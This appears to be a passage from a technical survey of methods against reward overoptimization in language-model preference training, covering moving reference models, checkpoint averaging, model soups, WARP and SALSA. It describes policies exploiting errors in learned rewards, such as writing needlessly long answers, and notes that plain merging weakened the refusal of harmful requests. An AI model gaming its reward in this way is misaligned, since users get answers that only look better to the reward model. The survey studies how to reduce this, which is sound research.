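|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform average of the SFT model and all policies so far | 1 | 1.5 | 1.83 | 5.2 |
| Mix of 10% SFT model and 90% latest policy | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 10 |
| Latest policy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 100 |

With the uniform average, the multiple after $n$ rounds is $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n$, which grows without limit but more and more slowly. With an EMA reference, the multiple grows by $\mu$ in each round after the first, so drift has no limit there either. Only a mix that always includes a fixed share of the SFT model gives a limit above 1, which is 10 in this case.

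Under these assumptions, every schedule for moving the reference reaches only policies that a fixed reference could reach at some smaller $\beta$. Moving the reference therefore shifts the policy along the same overoptimization curve, usually towards more optimization. In practice, a moving reference can raise the curve only because real training follows a different path or because later rounds use new data.

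### Elastic Reset and TR-DPO

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) introduced a method that, at regular intervals, replaces the policy with an exponential moving average (EMA) of its own weights, then resets the EMA to the initial model. Because each new EMA starts from the initial model, the policy's drift from that model stays bounded. For example, if training moves the weights by the same amount in every cycle and the initial model still makes up half of the EMA when a cycle ends, the starting points of successive cycles approach a limit about 0.56 of one cycle's movement away from the initial model.

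The method beat the baselines on translation through an intermediate language, on a film-review task with GPT-2, and on a technical chatbot built from LLaMA-7B. The paper compares methods by plotting performance against drift, which is better than comparing only final scores. But the chatbot's reported improvement is in the learned reward that training maximized, so it doesn't show that the answers exploited that reward less.

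Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference instead of the policy. Their method, TR-DPO, has two versions. The soft update is an EMA of the policy, computed at every training step:

$$\theta_{\text{ref}}\leftarrow\mu\,\theta+(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{ref}}.$$

The hard update copies the policy into the reference once every $\tau$ steps.

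Gorbatovski and colleagues expected updating the reference to reduce overoptimization because the DPO loss flattens as the implicit-reward margin $m$ between the preferred and rejected responses grows. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-m)$, which is about 0.05 at a margin of 3. Copying the policy into the reference returns the margin to zero and the weight to 0.5. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses, and Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the flattened loss makes this hard to reverse, so probability moves to text outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues had seen this happen in a simulated decision tree. In the same tree, TR-DPO reduced the probability of sequences outside the data and raised that of the preferred ones.

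The TR-DPO paper acknowledges that the method loosens the constraint keeping the model close to the SFT model, but argues that more drift is harmless if quality improves. The paper tests this by training Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data at several values of $\beta$ and measuring KL from the original SFT model. GPT-4 scored the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. At low KL, ordinary DPO and TR-DPO scored about the same. At higher KL, both versions of TR-DPO scored better than DPO at the same KL. They also reached a higher peak, and DPO's scores began to fall at a lower KL than theirs.

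This comparison is needed to tell whether the curve is higher or the model has only moved along the same curve, and the result favours a higher curve. However, the test was small and used an automatic judge, and the mean scores were within about one point of each other on a ten-point scale. Conservatism does not explain the improvement, because the policy and the reference both come from a single run, and the loss contains no penalty for disagreement between models.

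Averaging seems to contribute little to it. At $\mu=0.6$, the soft reference is on average less than one step behind the policy, so it is practically the latest policy. The hard update, which doesn't average anything, worked about as well. With Llama-3-8B trained from its base model, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for the soft update and 27.7% for the hard one. (The DPO figure came from an earlier paper whose set-up they copied.)

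Updating the reference model too quickly can make TR-DPO much worse than ordinary DPO. On Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B, TR-DPO with hard updates every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO in 47.4% of comparisons and lost in 42.0%. With hard updates every 64 steps, it won only 30.4% and lost 59.6%, and with soft updates at $\mu=0.8$ it won 19.0% and lost 75.4%. Yet Llama 3 did well with $\mu=0.8$ and with hard updates every 32 steps, so the safe speed depends on the model and the data. Even at the settings chosen for Pythia, TR-DPO won more often than it lost in only eight of twelve comparisons across three model sizes and two datasets.

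*GTR-Turbo* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a merge of all the model's earlier checkpoints as the reference for its KL penalty. The paper trains a vision-language model to play a card game in which it must build a formula equal to 24. The model succeeded in 53.5% of games, compared with 3.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning, which led to repetitive and incoherent outputs. A KL penalty towards the initial checkpoint did not give the same stable improvement. The best results came from a merging method that discards small and conflicting weight changes, but plain averaging also worked. Averaging stabilized training here, but because the game checks the answers, the experiment didn't test whether it also resists errors in a learned reward. Ramé and colleagues' WARP, which does use a learned reward, also penalizes KL divergence from an EMA of the policy before it merges separate runs.

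### Two KL penalties in DAR

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, keep the SFT model in the reference permanently. Standard RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, limits each update to stay near the current policy $\pi_t$ and separately penalizes distance from the SFT model. He and colleagues argue that as these two models move apart, few policies remain close to both, and that this excludes some with high reward. They replace the two constraints with one weighted penalty:

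$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\beta\big(w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}})+(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\big).$$

Here $A$ is the response's reward minus the average reward for the prompt, and $w$ is the share of the penalty that belongs to the SFT model. Combining the logarithms shows that the two penalties equal a single KL penalty towards a normalized geometric mixture, up to a constant. The optimum is

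$$\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}^{\,w}\,\pi_t^{\,1-w}\,e^{A/\beta}.$$

Averaging the two models' weights would produce this mixture if the logits were linear in the weights, but the method, called DAR, works directly with the models' probabilities. It samples responses from the current policy and fine-tunes on them, weighting each response by $(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_t)^w e^{A/\beta}$, up to a cap.

If the updates converge, $\pi_t$ and $\pi^*$ become the same policy. Setting them equal gives

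$$\pi\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}\,e^{A/(w\beta)},$$

which is the ordinary RLHF optimum with penalty strength $w\beta$. At $w=0.1$ the final constraint is ten times weaker than $\beta$ suggests, and at $w=0$ it disappears. In He and colleagues' experiments, lowering $w$ improved performance and made responses longer. At $w=0$ the policy exploited the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which never reached the token that ends a response. A permanent share for the SFT model therefore matters even when it is small.

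DAR did well in tests where one language model supplied the reward and another judged the result. With Qwen2-7B, it beat the initial model in 92.4% of comparisons on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, the next-best method. Most of the lead came from summarization, where DAR scored 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, they scored 85.8% and 85.5%. The moving reference probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since reward collapsed in a version that used the same two penalties with standard reinforcement learning.

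He and colleagues also plot reward against KL, and DAR has the best trade-off on all three tasks. But they measure DAR's KL from the moving mixture and the other methods' KL from the initial model. Near the fixed point, and for small changes, the KL from the mixture is $w^2$ times the KL from the SFT model. At $w=0.1$, DAR's plotted KL could be about a hundredth of the policy's KL from the SFT model, so the plot doesn't show whether DAR raises the overoptimization curve.

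### Learned merging weights in TPMM-DPO

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, apply checkpoint averaging directly to overoptimization in iterative DPO. After each round, they merge the policies so far into the reference for the next:

$$\theta^*=\sum_{t=0}^{T}w_t\,\theta^{(t)},\qquad w=\operatorname{softmax}(s),$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting model and $\theta^{(t)}$ the policy after round $t$. With all the policies frozen, they adjust only the scores $s$ to minimize

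$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)+\kappa\sum_t w_t\log w_t,$$

averaging the first term over the preference pairs. That term favours merges that make the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. The second is the negative of the weights' entropy, multiplied by a coefficient $\kappa$, and it discourages putting all the weight on one policy.

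Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on 12,000 examples from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, with $\beta=0.1$. After each round, the current policy generated new responses, and the reward model UltraRM-13B scored them to form new preference pairs. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of the pairs to simulate labelling errors. They used GPT-4.1-nano to compare the policies with the SFT model on helpfulness prompts and on prompts from UltraFeedback, which they had not used in training.

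| Reference for the next round | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | UltraFeedback win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest policy (iterative DPO) | 61.5% | 59.7% | 51.1% |
| Simple average | 62.4% | 63.7% | 57.2% |
| Learned weights | 62.9% | 68.4% | 58.7% |

Simple averaging prevented the decline in round three. Relocation could explain much of this. By the earlier calculation, a simple average takes the policy to 1.83 multiples of $r/\beta$ by round three, close to the 2 that iterative DPO reaches in round two, its best round. On UltraFeedback prompts, the simple average in round three did no better than the 57.4% that iterative DPO scored in round two.

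The result for learned weights on the training task is harder to explain this way. A parabola through iterative DPO's scores in the three rounds peaks at 61.7%, well below the 68.4% for learned weights. Longer answers don't seem to be responsible either, since a separate length-controlled win rate in round three was 38.8% with learned weights, 31.6% with a simple average and 23.4% for iterative DPO. On UltraFeedback prompts, though, the learned weights beat iterative DPO's best round by only 1.3 points.

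The entropy term had a large effect. Without it, the weights collapsed onto a single policy and the win rate was 63.0%. The win rate peaked at 68.4% with $\kappa=0.1$ and fell to 64.8% at $\kappa=0.5$, where the weights were nearly uniform. Fu and Xue chose $\kappa$ using the same win rates that they report, so 68.4% is the best of six settings. The settings on either side also reached about 67%, however.

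They then repeated the training with different shares of flipped labels. Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in round one, so their round-one results are the same.

| Labels flipped | Both, round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
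| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 48.5% | 46.4% |

Cancelling label noise cannot be the main reason for the improvement. In round three, TPMM-DPO led iterative DPO by 6.9 points with no flipped labels, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Keeping the policy closer to the SFT model doesn't explain the lead on clean labels either. Iterative DPO was still improving there, so a policy that had moved less far along the same path should have scored lower. The merged reference may have led training along a better path. But Fu and Xue don't report KL from the SFT model or vary $\beta$, so better-tuned iterative DPO might close part of the gap.

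At 70% flipped labels, the third round brought no benefit. TPMM-DPO still scored above iterative DPO, but it had fallen below its own first round and below the SFT model, whose win rate against itself is 50% by definition. Most labels favour the worse response at this noise level, so every round trains the policy in the wrong direction, and keeping the SFT model would have been better than any amount of this training. The merged reference halved the drop in win rate below the SFT model, from 7.2 points to 3.6, as a shorter move in the same direction would.

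Randomly flipped preference labels are also an easier test than the errors that usually cause overoptimization. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the flips weaken the preference signal without favouring any kind of answer. A systematic error in the reward pushes every round in the same direction, and learning the merging weights can't correct it, because those weights also come from preference data.

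Fu and Xue report that UltraRM-13B, which they call the gold reward model, gave an average score of 0.589 to iterative DPO and 0.681 to learned weights in round three. But UltraRM-13B also labelled the training pairs for the later rounds, so its score is not an independent gold reward. The judgements of GPT-4.1-nano are better evidence, though they come from a small automatic judge and cover only one 3-billion-parameter model. The experiment supports using averaged checkpoints as a training reference, but it doesn't test whether deploying their average would reduce reward errors, because the deployed model is the policy from the last round.

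## Averaging policies from separate training runs

A merged policy, or soup, is the average of the final weights from separate runs that start from the same reference model. These runs have less in common than checkpoints from one run, so averaging them can cancel more noise and more of the errors peculiar to one run. Averaging also moves the policy back towards the reference model, because task vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. Either effect can improve the merged policy.

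### Model soups

The term "model soup" comes from work on image classifiers. Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the most accurate version and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the versions' weights. Their uniform soup includes every version. For their greedy soup, they ranked the versions by accuracy on held-out images, tried adding each in turn, and kept it only if the average remained at least as accurate on those images.

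They fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, 72 times on the ImageNet photographs, each time with a randomly chosen learning rate, training length and other settings. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet and on five sets of unfamiliar images, such as sketches. The ensembles keep the models separate and average their logits.

| Model | ImageNet | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
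| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2% | 50.8% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | 49.4% |

The greedy soup nearly matched the full ensemble, although it takes no more compute to run than one model and the ensemble requires running all 72. For random pairs of models, soups and ensembles were about equally accurate at small learning rates, but ensembles were more accurate at high ones. The linear approximation would predict this, since larger steps tend to move the models' weights further apart, and averaging weights that are far apart no longer averages the logits.

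The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but much better on unfamiliar images. The WiSE-FT experiments showed that interpolating one fine-tuned classifier towards its starting point can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar images, so part of the soup's robustness may come from being closer to that point. Wortsman and colleagues also found that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their task vectors was wider. A wider angle suggests that the models make less similar errors, but it also puts their average closer to the starting point, so either could explain the correlation.

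Greedy selection is hard to transfer to preference training. Held-out images have correct labels, but held-out prompts usually have only a proxy reward, and choosing runs by that reward favours the ones that exploit it. In the earlier example with three responses, a developer with a gold reward would drop run 1, raising the probability of the good response from 42% to 58%.

### How averaging shortens the task vector

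Suppose that $M$ runs have task vectors of equal length $l$ and that the cosine of the angle between any two of them is $c$. The squared length of their average is

$$\Big\|\frac1M\sum_i\delta_i\Big\|^2=\frac{Ml^2+M(M-1)\,c\,l^2}{M^2}=l^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)c}{M}.$$

If the task vectors are orthogonal, $c=0$ and the average has length $l/\sqrt M$. Averaging two runs therefore leaves 71% of the original length, and averaging four leaves 50%. The formula has the same form as Afrin and Shihab's expression for the error variance of an ensemble's mean, with the cosine $c$ in place of the correlation between errors.

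Policies trained with reinforcement learning come close to the orthogonal case. Ramé and colleagues found angles of about 90° and compare them with the 40° to 80° found earlier for supervised fine-tuning. They suspect the difference arises because each reinforcement learning policy trains on its own responses, while supervised runs all imitate the same answers. At 60°, an average of four runs would keep 79% of the length, so averaging moves supervised models back toward their starting weights much less.

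### Relocation and noise removal give different predictions

Suppose first that averaging only shortens the task vector, and that the distance $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ shrinks in the same proportion. With constants $a=3.303$ and $b=1$, the overoptimization law of Gao and colleagues peaks at $d=10$, with a gold reward of 10. The table shows the effect on policies that start on either side of this peak.

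| Runs averaged | Past the peak: $d$ | Gold reward | Short of the peak: $d$ | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6.1 | 8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 10.0 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 16 | 5 | 8.5 | 2 | 5.2 |

Averaging four runs that went to $d=20$ raises the gold reward from 6.1 to 10, but halving the weight change of a single run would have had the same effect. Averaging four runs that stopped at $d=8$ lowers the gold reward from 9.8 to 7.7. Adding more runs doesn't reliably help, since each one moves the average closer to the initial weights.

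The rival prediction treats part of each task vector as noise. Write $g$ for the gradient of the gold reward at the reference weights. To first order, a task vector $\delta$ changes the gold reward by $g\cdot\delta$, so the average of $M$ runs changes it by

$$g\cdot\frac1M\sum_i\delta_i=\frac1M\sum_i g\cdot\delta_i,$$

which is the average of the runs' own gains. If the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has no consistent effect on the reward, each run's gain comes from the part that all runs share, $u+v$, and the merged policy keeps all of it. A single run scaled down to the same length keeps only $1/\sqrt M$ of it. With four runs, the merged policy therefore has twice the gain of a shrunken single run.

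This is compatible with nearly orthogonal task vectors. At a cosine of 0.01, the part that the task vectors share is a tenth of the length of each one. Averaging four runs gives a vector about half as long but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the shared part is about a fifth of the averaged vector's length.

Policies that stopped short of the peak provide the best test, because past the peak an improvement is consistent with both accounts. Under the relocation account, averaging four runs at $d=8$ should lower the gold reward to 7.7, whereas under the noise-removal account it should stay near 9.8, well above the old curve's value at the new distance. On either side of the peak, the control should be a single run interpolated to the same KL as the averaged policy.

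### The four steps of WARP

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) on Gemma 7B, an open language model from Google, with a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm called REINFORCE. WARP has four steps.

1. Train several policies from the same starting model, penalizing each one's KL divergence from the EMA of its own weights.
2. Merge the policies with spherical interpolation, which preserves the length of their task vectors.
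3. Interpolate the merged policy towards the starting model.
4. Use an interpolated policy as the starting model for the next iteration.

Ramé and colleagues compared the moving reference in the first step with a fixed one. With the SFT model as a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$, the learned reward levelled off at about −0.62 (higher is better). With $\beta=0.01$, the fixed reference matched the moving one at low KL but levelled off at about −0.46. With no penalty, the KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving reference, which adds 1% of the current weights at every training step, gave the best reward at a given KL. Since the comparison includes several values of $\beta$, a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the improvement, at least as measured by the learned reward.

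For two task vectors at an angle $\Omega$, the spherical merge with mixing weight $t$ is

$$\delta_{\text{sph}}=\frac{\sin((1-t)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_1+\frac{\sin(t\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,\delta_2.$$

At $t=\frac12$, both coefficients equal $\sin(\Omega/2)/\sin\Omega$, which simplifies to $1/(2\cos(\Omega/2))$. The merge is then

$$\delta_{\text{sph}}=\frac{1}{\cos(\Omega/2)}\cdot\frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},$$

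the plain average multiplied by $1/\cos(\Omega/2)$. For orthogonal task vectors this factor is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the spherical merge is the plain average extrapolated by $\alpha=0.41$. At 60°, $\alpha$ is only 0.15.

The extrapolation returns the noise to its original size and makes the shared part 1.41 times as large. A spherical merge therefore preserves the distance in weights from the reference model, but more of that distance comes from what the runs have in common, including any error they learned from the same reward model.

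Ramé and colleagues merge more than two policies by adding them one at a time, giving the $M$th a mixing weight of $1/M$. They call this generalization certainly suboptimal, and it weights the policies unequally when their task vectors are orthogonal. For five such policies, the coefficients are 0.54, 0.54, 0.44, 0.36 and 0.31 in the order of merging. The merge enlarges the shared part by a factor of 2.19, the sum of these coefficients. An equal merge that preserves length would enlarge it by a similar factor, $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. Ramé and colleagues report that results varied little across repeated experiments.

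### Results on Gemma 7B

In the main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained policies for 9,000 steps and merged two of them. The spherical merge had a higher reward than either policy, at slightly higher KL. Plain averaging mainly lowered the KL and had less effect on the reward. Merging more policies made this difference clearer, raising the reward of spherical merges and lowering the KL of plain averages. The geometry implies this result if the policies share a useful direction for the learned reward and the noise in their weights also affects their output.

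Interpolating the merged policy towards its starting point gives a curve of reward against KL. For merges of up to five policies, this curve lay above the training curves of the individual runs, and merging five did best. Interpolating a single run helped much less than merging two runs and then interpolating. Averaging four checkpoints from one run, at 6,000 to 9,000 steps, before interpolating gave no improvement. These controls are evidence that merging does more than shorten the task vector, since otherwise interpolation alone should have matched the merge.

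Ramé and colleagues also compared the two kinds of merge by extrapolating the plain average. If two runs' weight changes have the same lengths and the same angle between them in every layer, both merges lie on one line through the starting weights and should trace the same curve. The curves were similar at low KL, but spherical merging did better at high KL. They applied spherical merging separately to each of the model's 28 layers, so differences in angle between layers may explain the gap.

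The interpolation results also suggest that the relocation table overstates how far averaging moves a policy back along the overoptimization curve. KL fell almost in proportion to $\eta$, whereas very close to the reference model it falls with the square of $\eta$. If KL is proportional to the length of the task vector, halving that length only divides $d$ by about 1.4. An average of four runs would then move back only as far as the table shows for an average of two.

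For the iterative version, they trained two policies in each of five iterations and usually started the next iteration from the merged policy at $\eta=0.3$. The curve of reward against KL improved every time, though by less in the later iterations. Starting the second iteration from $\eta=0.5$ instead of 0.3 gave better results at high KL but worse results at a KL below 65. Merging all four policies from the two versions of the second iteration worked best, but took twice as much training.

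Because the learned reward could be misleading at high KL, Ramé and colleagues also compared the policies' answers to held-out prompts with answers from three Mistral models. An answer judged "slightly better", "better" or "much better" scored 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. Worse answers scored negative points, and ties scored zero.

| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
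|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with an EMA reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first iteration improved on the single run by 0.05 to 0.07 points, equivalent to turning ties into slight wins on 10% to 14% of the prompts. The scores stopped rising after the third iteration, although the curve of learned reward against KL was still improving. This could be the start of overoptimization, but the later changes are at most 0.02 points, too small to establish a decline.

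The third-iteration policy also beat Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release, on six benchmarks. It scored 66.8% to Gemma's 55.6% on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, 45.4% to 39.0% on the MBPP programming problems, and 57.6% to 56.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because these figures compare two complete training procedures, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from merging without the unmerged policies' scores.

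### The missing gold reward

The main WARP runs shared one reward model and differed only in the order of the prompts, so averaging them cannot cancel that model's errors. It was the largest reward model available, so Ramé and colleagues had no stronger one to serve as a gold reward. They acknowledge that policies can exploit their reward model at high KL. The curves described above therefore show how efficiently a policy converts KL into learned reward. At any given KL, no policy can earn more learned reward than the exact RLHF optimum, $\pi^*$. A merged policy that scores higher than its members at the same KL is closer to that optimum, which reflects all the reward model's errors, so its gold reward could be higher or lower than theirs.

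The bias towards length is direct evidence of a shared error. The policies wrote longer answers as the KL rose, and at the same KL, those from the third iteration wrote longer answers than those from the first. Merging didn't remove this bias, and the larger shared component in each spherical merge may have strengthened it. When Ramé and colleagues subtracted 0.0005 points from the reward for each unit of length in one run, the answers became much shorter. That run helped because it used a different reward. Merging policies trained on different rewards can cancel errors that remain when every policy is trained on the same reward.

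The preference comparisons are the paper's best evidence that merging produces better answers, because they use a score other than the training reward. But they don't match the policies on KL or include a single run interpolated to the best $\eta$, so relocation could explain part of the gain, even though it doesn't explain the reward curves.

### Training length before merging

How long to train each policy before merging also depends on what the developer measures. Ramé and colleagues found that longer reinforcement learning before the merge gave higher reward at high KL and, with a smaller $\eta$, at low KL too. They measured this with the learned reward, so the longer runs may have learned more of that reward's errors.

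Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, used independent benchmarks and found the opposite for plain averaging. They fine-tuned five Qwen 3.5 experts at each of three sizes (0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters), one each for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual text and safety. They saved checkpoints of each expert from a quarter to five times the training length that gave its lowest held-out loss, then merged the five experts at each stage.

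Plain averages scored highest when the experts had trained for only 25% to 75% of the length that worked best for each one individually. At five times that length, accuracy had fallen by 14 to 23 percentage points on average over four of the domains. TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves sign conflicts, did best with overtrained experts, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with experts stopped at the usual point.

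The experts remained mergeable. The loss barrier between pairs grew with training but was still moderate at five times the best training length. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that overtrained experts contain more idiosyncratic changes, which TIES removes before averaging. Their experiments cover only one model family, one fine-tuning recipe and a constant learning rate.

On a test of refusing harmful requests, the 4-billion-parameter plain average refused at most 25.5% of the time, while TIES reached 68.5%. Only one of the five experts had trained on safety data, and plain averaging keeps just a fifth of each expert's task vector. It therefore weakens whatever only one expert learned, whether that is a useful ability or noise. This also limits its use against reward errors, since it weakens corrections and faults equally when only one run found them.

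These were supervised models trained on different data, so the best training lengths may not apply to repeated preference-training runs, where every policy learns the same task. But the results are a reason not to choose the training length by each policy's individual score, especially if that score is the learned reward.

### A soup as the reference model

A developer can also use a soup to constrain training. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (*SALSA*, 2024) trained two SFT models on the same demonstrations with different random seeds. They then started PPO from one of them and penalized KL divergence from the soup of the two.

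Before any preference training, the average of two SFT models scored higher under the reward model than either one. With three SFT models, reward was highest near the centre of the triangle they form and decreased outside it. The average may therefore be a better model for the policy to stay close to during preference training.

GPT-4 Turbo compared SALSA's answers with those of ordinary PPO. The table gives SALSA's wins, losses and ties, in that order.

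| Benchmark | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 29 / 21 / 110 | 30 / 24 / 105 | 37 / 14 / 109 |
| Arena-Hard | 102 / 62 / 335 | 109 / 65 / 326 | 154 / 117 / 229 |
| UltraFeedback | 477 / 447 / 1,075 | 497 / 401 / 1,102 | 174 / 147 / 1,660 |

SALSA won more often than it lost in all nine comparisons, but ties were common, so its win rate was only 51% to 57% when each tie counts as half a win. If the comparisons are independent, five of the nine differences exceed two standard errors, including all three on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical questions.

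The best KL penalty $\beta$ was 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA, so SALSA could optimize the reward much harder. PPO at 0.2 barely improved on its SFT model in most comparisons, so it may have stopped well short of its peak. When its penalty was lowered to 0.01, the policy produced gibberish. Chegini and colleagues take this as evidence that the region around the soup is safer to explore. Without a plot of both methods' scores against KL, though, SALSA may just be further along the same trade-off between reward and KL. Some of its improvement may also come from moving the policy towards a better SFT model, which could be tested by comparing SALSA with the soup before any PPO training.

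Chegini and colleagues tried replacing the soup with two separate penalties, one for each SFT model. This policy scored 48.4% and 47.2% against ordinary PPO on the two benchmarks they tested, which is within the noise of an even result. The two methods are closely related, because two KL penalties combine into one towards a geometric mixture, as they did in DAR. For SFT models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, at each token,

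$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\bar\pi)-\log N(h),$$

where $\bar\pi$ is their normalized geometric mean and $N(h)$ its normalizing sum, as before. If logits are linear in the weights, $\bar\pi$ is the soup. The remaining term, $-\log N(h)$, is zero when the two models agree on the next token and positive when they disagree. For two tokens to which one model gives 90% and 10% and the other gives 10% and 90%, it is 0.51.

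Two separate penalties are thus a form of conservatism, because they discourage the policy from writing text on which the SFT models disagree about what comes next. The soup omits that term. Conservatism about the reference models brought no visible benefit in this experiment, but the test was small and provides little evidence about conservatism towards reward models.

SALSA also had its own problem, which was that its responses shrank towards zero length when the penalty was strong. The policy starts at some distance from the soup, so every token adds to the penalty, and an empty response avoids it.

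Like WARP, SALSA trains on a single reward model. It averages models from before preference training, so the averaging can reduce noise from supervised fine-tuning but cannot cancel errors that different policies learned from the reward. Chegini and colleagues found that SALSA's answers had a higher average reward than PPO's, but both methods were trained to maximize that reward.

### Merging in released models

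Merging is now used outside research experiments. Google used an improved version of WARP in Gemma 3's reinforcement learning, according to the model's 2025 technical report. Cohere's report on Command A, also from 2025, describes merging separately trained expert models. Kozodoi and colleagues note that companies commonly fine-tune small models for particular tasks, and that serving one merged model usually costs less than serving several.

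These uses are good evidence that merging is practical and that developers think it improves their models or saves money. They are weak evidence about how merging affects reward errors, because a released model combines many changes to data, rewards and training, and there is usually no otherwise identical unmerged version for comparison.

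## Merging policies trained on different objectives

Averaging can't remove errors that all the policies learned from one reward model, but policies trained on different rewards may make different errors. Developers merge such policies to balance conflicting goals. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), for example, describes merging a DPO policy trained on preferences for empathy with one trained on preferences for safety. Developers also merge policies to combine several imperfect reward models for a single goal, such as four models that all estimate how good an answer is.

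Merging policies trained on different objectives uses the same arithmetic as merging several models trained for one goal, but only merging for one goal resembles a reward ensemble. If two estimates of the same quality disagree, at least one is wrong, whereas a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward can disagree without either being wrong because they measure different qualities.

### One policy per reward

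In the Rewarded Soups method of Rame and colleagues, several reinforcement-learning runs start from the same fine-tuned model, and each run $i$ maximizes its own reward $R_i$. The merged policy has the weights

$$\theta_\lambda=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1.$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ after training by trying many combinations on validation prompts and keeping the one that scores highest on the user's own reward. The usual alternative, joint training, optimizes a single policy for a weighted sum of the rewards and needs a new run whenever the reward weights change.

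Besides linear connectivity, the method depends on a stronger hypothesis from Rame and colleagues, that varying $\lambda$ reaches every combination of rewards that Pareto-optimal policies achieve. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another.

If this hypothesis holds, then for any user whose true reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i p_iR_i$ with no negative weights, some soup is optimal. The policy that maximizes this sum must be Pareto-optimal, because a policy that beat it on every reward would also have a higher sum. By the hypothesis, some soup earns the same rewards as this policy, so it is also optimal.

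This lemma covers mistakes in how a developer weights the rewards, but not errors in the rewards themselves. If every reward model overrates long answers, the user's true reward is not a weighted sum of the models' scores, so the lemma doesn't apply.

### Comparison with joint training

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B. For summarization, they used one reward model that scored mainly completeness and another that scored factual accuracy. They varied $\lambda$ between the two policies and compared the resulting curve of rewards with that of policies trained jointly at several weightings. They measured the area between each curve and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On Reuters news, the soups scored 0.367 and joint training 0.340. On Reddit posts, the soups scored 1.176 and joint training 1.186. The soups, which required only two training runs, therefore did somewhat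 worse than joint training on Reuters and about equally well on Reddit.

A close result is what the linear approximation predicts. Because averaging weights then averages implicit rewards, merging policies that are exact optima for their rewards $r_i$ at the same $\beta$ gives

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta\sum_i\lambda_i r_i\Big),$$

which is also the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use this formula to predict the result of reinforcement learning on a new reward without running it. They mix the policies' outputs, not their weights. When the new reward was a combination of the old ones, the mixture recovered most of the reward that actual training gained, often with an error no larger than the difference between two training runs. They also note that averaging weights works less well as the number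 of models grows.

Soups sometimes beat joint training. Rame and colleagues speculate that this is because averaging weights reduces variance, as it does when all the runs share one objective. This explanation is plausible, but the difference on Reddit is small enough that it may be noise.

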